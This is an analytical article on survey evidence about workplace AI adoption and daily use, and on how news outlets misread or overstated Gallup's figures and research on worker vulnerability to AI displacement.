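Adoption rose 7.3 percentage points between November 2025 and October 2026, while the survey wording stayed the same. Businesses had predicted much of this growth. During the supplement period, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and between 20.6% and 21.8% reported using it six months later.

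In late 2025, the share of workers employed by firms that used AI was about 1.8 times the share of firms that used it. The ratio was similar in February 2024, when those shares were 9% and 5%. If the ratio still holds, the 25% of firms now using AI employ about 44% of workers at US businesses. That is fairly close to the 49% of employees who told Gallup in August that their organization had integrated AI.

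Spending records suggest wider adoption. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts how many of its customers pay AI companies. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half did in September 2026. The data cover only Ramp's customers, although the blog describes the figure as a share of "all businesses", and these customers may be more willing than most firms to buy new software. The count also excludes free tools and AI built into other products, so including them would probably raise the figure.

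### From an adopting employer to a daily user

In late 2025, 38% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, but only 12% used AI every day. Even if every daily user worked at one of these organizations, fewer than a third of the employees there would be daily users. In August 2026, the figures were 49% and 16%, so the upper limit was still about a third. Adoption has spread to more workplaces, but there is no clear sign that daily use has become more common within them.

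Many employers that have adopted AI use it in only part of the business. In the Census supplement, 57% of adopting firms used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. A manufacturer whose marketing team writes advertisements with a chatbot counts as an adopter, even if nobody on the factory floor has access to it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most firms either don't use AI or don't use it very intensively.

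Some of the AI that employers adopt isn't a tool for employees. The Atlanta Fed's figures of 78% and 54% imply that about 24% of the labor force works at firms that use some kind of AI but no language models. A bank's system for screening card payments, for example, runs automatically, so clerks don't use it. Employees who have access to a chatbot may not use it every day either, as Gallup's results on holdouts show. About 35% of the executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey use AI for no more than an hour a week.

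Poor communication may also keep daily use down, since employees who don't know their company has an approved tool are unlikely to use it every day. In August 2026, only 26% of employees said their organization had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI, just over half the share who said it had integrated the technology.

Workers can also use AI daily when their employer has not adopted it. In late 2025, 46% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, but only 38% said their organization had integrated it. At least 8% of employees, or about 12 million people, were therefore using AI without reporting that their employer had adopted it. By August 2026 this minimum had fallen to 4%, as reported adoption rose faster than use.

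The true number is larger, because many employees at adopting organizations don't use AI. Gallup's February 2026 figures allow a rough estimate for frequent users. About half of the employees in organizations that provided AI tools used AI frequently, and 41% of all employees said their organization had integrated AI. If the two groups of organizations are the same, about 20% of all employees were frequent users at these organizations, out of 28% overall. More than a quarter of frequent users would then work elsewhere or not know that their employer had adopted AI.

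Some of these people use their own tools without approval, a practice often called "shadow AI". Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 that found a good deal of AI use that managers or IT departments didn't know about or hadn't approved. But using a personal tool isn't always against the rules, as Gene Walinski's case at Home Depot shows.

Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the difference between surveys of workers and surveys of firms, because executives now report such high adoption themselves. The Census supplement supports this view. Workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41% and 32%. Haltiwanger says the gap was smaller than the researchers expected. He thinks it reflects firms that know some staff use AI for tasks such as email but don't require them to.

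That evidence can't show how common shadow AI is, because businesses fill in the Census form and can report only the use they know about. An employee who hides their chatbot use from their manager would be missing from both Census figures but could still be counted in Gallup's 12%. Gallup could measure this group by asking AI users who provides the tool and whether their employer allows it.

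## How did news outlets read the survey?

News outlets mostly copied Gallup's percentages correctly but drew opposite conclusions from them. The Associated Press wrote that workers had adopted AI at "a remarkable pace", while other outlets led with the half of workers who never use it or reported that adoption had stalled. Both readings have some basis, because total use had more than doubled since 2023 but barely changed since August 2025. A few reports also contained errors that changed the meaning, such as presenting August's results as year-end ones.

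### Remarkable pace or stalled adoption

In the AP story, O'Brien and Sanders wrote that nearly half of workers used AI, up from 21% in 2023. They didn't mention that 49% of employees never used it, or that Gallup had called total use flat. They wrote that adoption "could be starting to plateau", but only in a passage about technology workers.

Newspapers and websites that carry AP stories can write their own headlines. The Philadelphia Inquirer used a neutral headline about how Americans use AI at work. Fortune's headline featured Gene Walinski, the Home Depot associate who consults an AI assistant about once an hour. Walinski is unusual, since only 10% of retail workers used AI daily.

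At Sherwood News, Jones also used 2023 as the baseline and stressed that daily use had tripled, although it rose by fewer percentage points than total use. Tech.co's *Poll* also put the 12% figure in its headline.

AP and Sherwood News focused on users and on the change since 2023, while other outlets reported nearly the same figures with a very different emphasis. Allwork.Space's *Half Of Workers Never Use AI, According To New Gallup Report* (2026) focused on non-users. *AI use deepens, but adoption stalls*, on the local news site FingerLakes1, focused on the latest quarter and reported that overall adoption had "stopped growing".

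Reports conflicted even on the one-point rise in total use, from 45% to 46%. Becker's Hospital Review and Jones both wrote that daily, frequent and total use had all grown, while FingerLakes1 wrote that total use "didn't budge". Gallup's word, "flat", is the most accurate, because the rise was within the margin of sampling error. But total use reached 53% by August 2026, so "stalls" described only one quarter.

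FingerLakes1 also suggested that many employers had paused large-scale rollouts of AI. It based this on the share of employees who said their organization had integrated AI, which hardly changed. That share can't be used to detect a pause, because employees whose company already used AI in one department could answer yes both before and after it gave the tools to everyone else.

Jones went beyond the data in the other direction, taking the 49% as a sign that the AI boom had not reached some professions at all. That figure covers the whole workforce and doesn't show that any profession was untouched. Even in retail, a third of workers used AI.

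### How The Independent reworded AP's story

The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* follows AP's story almost paragraph by paragraph, with the same figures and interviews. Several of the changes in wording make its claims stronger:

| O'Brien and Sanders | The Independent |
|---|---|
| "Some 12%" use AI daily | "A significant 12%" use AI daily |
| The survey "found" how many workers use AI | The survey "highlights a rapid acceleration" |
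| The rise "points to the impact" of the boom that ChatGPT sparked | The rise is "largely attributed to" that boom |
| Industry and government promote AI, and the investment in it will need more buyers | The promotion is "driven by the need to justify" the investment |
| 21% used AI "at least occasionally" in 2023 | 21% reported "occasional AI use" in 2023 |

The most important change is the claim about ChatGPT. The Independent doesn't name anyone who attributes the rise largely to ChatGPT, and the published results don't include workers' reasons for starting to use AI. Gallup also has no figure from before ChatGPT's release. AP was already making an inference, but its wording allowed for other causes, such as employers supplying their own tools.

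Calling the latest quarter an "acceleration" is wrong. Daily use rose by two points in each of the last two quarters, while growth slowed from four points to three in frequent use and from five points to one in total use.

AP wrote that the AI industry and the US government heavily promote the technology, and separately that more people will have to buy AI tools to justify the investment. The Independent combined the two statements, presenting the need for more buyers as the reason the industry and the government promote AI.

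"Occasional" is also the wrong word for the 21%, since just over half of them (11% of all employees) already used AI at least a few times a week in 2023.

The Independent kept AP's cautious wording about a possible plateau in technology. It also repeated AP's small mistake of listing manufacturing among "service-based" sectors, although Kemp had written "production and service-based sectors".

### Harmless rounding and real errors

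Some differences from Gallup's figures are ordinary rounding. AP described the 57% of technology workers who use AI frequently as "about 6 in 10". Jacobs's TechSpot story, *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years*, omitted the "about". It also described the 26% of all employees who are frequent users as "nearly one in four", although 26% is slightly more than a quarter.

Both changes could mislead a reader who is following the trend, though they matter little to someone who only wants a general picture. In August, frequent use was 50% in technology and 23% overall. A reader who takes "six in ten" as 60% would think use in technology had risen ten points since August, rather than seven. "Nearly one in four" fits the August figure for all employees better than the November one.

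Jacobs's headline is a more serious problem. Only daily use tripled, and it took two and a half years.

Other outlets blurred Gallup's definitions. Allwork.Space wrote that 33% of retail workers used AI "at all", but Gallup's total leaves out people who use it once a year or less. Eberly, in *Gallup Data Shows Steady Growth in Workplace AI Use*, wrote that nearly half of respondents had "tried" AI at least occasionally, though "tried" could also describe someone who used a chatbot once and never returned to it.

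The biggest factual error was in AI News, a site run by TechForge (2026). Its article of 28 January described findings for the period to the end of December 2025 but took its details from the survey conducted that August:

| Measure | TechForge | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | about 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Total users | around 45% | 45% | 46% |
| Total users in finance | a little under 60% | 58% | 64% |
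| Employees unsure whether their employer had adopted AI | nearly a quarter | 23% | 21% |

The article correctly named August as the month of the survey, so it contradicted itself. Perhaps someone saw the news about the new wave and opened Gallup's older report. Readers missed the rise in daily use and the six-point gain in finance. Neither survey ran to the end of December, since the later one closed on 13 November.

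TechForge also wrote that around 45% of workers use AI "a few times a year", but that is the share who use it *at least* that often. About half of them used it at least a few times a week, so TechForge's wording makes regular users look like people who rarely use AI.

TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* covers the survey's next wave, which Gallup conducted from 4 to 19 February 2026. The article reports that 50% of employees used AI, "up 21%" from three years earlier, but 21% was the starting level. The increase was 29 percentage points, or almost 140%.

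TechRadar also wrote that the share of employees using AI "in some way" had reached half for the first time. That is true of Gallup's total users, but the share was already 51% in November if it includes people who use AI once a year or less.

### The 6.1 million workers in AP's story

AP also cited research by Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had identified 6.1 million US workers as heavily exposed to AI and less able to adapt if they lost their jobs. That number comes from Manning and Aguirre (2026), *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rather than from Gallup's survey. They calculated it by comparing 356 occupations on two measures.

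The first is exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help people do much faster. The second is adaptive capacity, which combines four characteristics with equal weight:

- workers' savings and other liquid wealth, minus unsecured debt
- how well their skills would transfer to other occupations, with growing occupations counting for more
- how densely jobs are concentrated where they live
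- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The researchers then ranked occupations on both measures, weighting each occupation by its number of workers. The 6.1 million people, 4.2% of the workers covered, work in occupations in the top quarter for exposure and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

Highly exposed workers are generally better placed to adapt than others. Of the 37.1 million workers in the top quarter for exposure, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, about 9.3 million of the 37.1 million would be in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, about 1.5 times as many as the researchers found. Manning told AP that most highly exposed workers are "pretty adaptable".

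The 6.1 million figure depends heavily on the researchers' 25% cutoff. Only ten of the highly exposed occupations in the paper's list score below it, and together they employ 6.1 million people. General office clerks account for 2.5 million of them and score 22%. If their score rose by just over three points and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 3.6 million.

Manning and Aguirre also published a version of the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. It gives a much lower count of vulnerable workers, 3.3 million, and covers 300 occupations instead of 356. Both versions find that vulnerable workers are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, so this finding is more reliable than either total.

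AP reported that about 86% of these workers are women, which matches the figure in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). AP also described them as concentrated in smaller cities, such as university towns and state capitals. These places have the highest shares of vulnerable workers, but large cities have more of them. The shares also vary little, from 3.1% to 5.2% in 90% of the areas studied.

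High exposure to AI doesn't guarantee that workers already use it a lot, although AP's paraphrase of Manning treats the two as similar. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between an occupation's predicted exposure and its observed use of AI, which is fairly strong but allows for exceptions.

Exposure to AI also doesn't predict who will lose their job. Jacobs wrote that Manning's research describes a growing divide between workers who can adapt and those "at risk of displacement". The study doesn't measure change over time, and Manning and Aguirre write that predicting displacement is beyond its scope. They estimate who would struggle most after losing a job, regardless of how likely they are to lose it.

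### How many workers expect to lose their jobs?

AP's January story also reported that few workers were concerned about AI replacing them. That finding came from an earlier Gallup survey in 2025, in which half of employees thought it "not at all likely" that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years. About six in ten had said so in 2023.

Concern has grown since then:

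| When | Question | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Job loss to technology within five years is very or somewhat likely | 15% |
| February 2026 | Same question | 18% |
| Published September 2026 | Worry that technology could make their job obsolete | 27%, up from 20% a year earlier |

The February figure comes from Kemp, and the September figure from Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. The nine-point difference between 18% and 27% can't be read as an increase, because Saad's question is about worry and Kemp's is about likelihood, and people can worry about something they consider unlikely. But both figures are higher than earlier results for the same question.

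TechRadar called the 18% "shocking", but most of those workers were not very certain. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that in most of Gallup's surveys, only about 3% to 4% of workers have called losing their job to technology "very likely".

Employees are more likely to expect job loss where their employer uses AI. In February, 23% of employees in organizations that had adopted it thought they were likely to lose their job, which implies about 15% among everyone else. They were also more likely than employees in organizations without AI to report both staff cuts (23% versus 16%) and expansion (34% versus 28%).

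At organizations with at least 10,000 staff, however, 33% of employees at AI adopters reported cuts and 30% reported expansion, compared with 23% and 36% at those without AI. The two groups may differ in many other ways, so these figures don't show that AI caused the cuts, but they may help explain why workers at large adopters would be uneasy.

*‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) was AP's April report on the February results. Fortune's headline referred to "AI resisters who smell their own extinction", which doesn't fit the story well. Scott Segal, the interviewee who expected AI to replace him, is a social worker who uses it regularly. According to the story, fear of losing a job was also a less common reason for avoiding AI than others, such as preferring to work without it.

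Segal's case fits Gallup's data better than the headline does. Makridis found that frequent AI users were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to fear losing their job within five years. People who use AI regularly may see how much of their work it can do. Part of the difference probably comes from their jobs, because workers in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks were also more fearful.

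People seem more worried about jobs in general than about their own. O'Brien and Sanders cite a Fox News poll from March 2026 in which about six in ten registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over five years. About seven in ten employed voters were not very or not at all concerned about their own job.

In the Fox Business story *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, Revell (2026) reports Gallup data in which only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason they lost their jobs. The true share could be higher, because workers don't always know why they were chosen, and a "restructuring" can involve AI.

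Revell's headline relies on another figure from the same data, that 62% of laid-off workers did not use AI. About half of all employees don't use it, so non-users seem to have lost their jobs more often. But non-users also tend to work in different industries and have less senior roles, which could explain the gap. The figures are not evidence that a worker could avoid a layoff by starting to use a chatbot.
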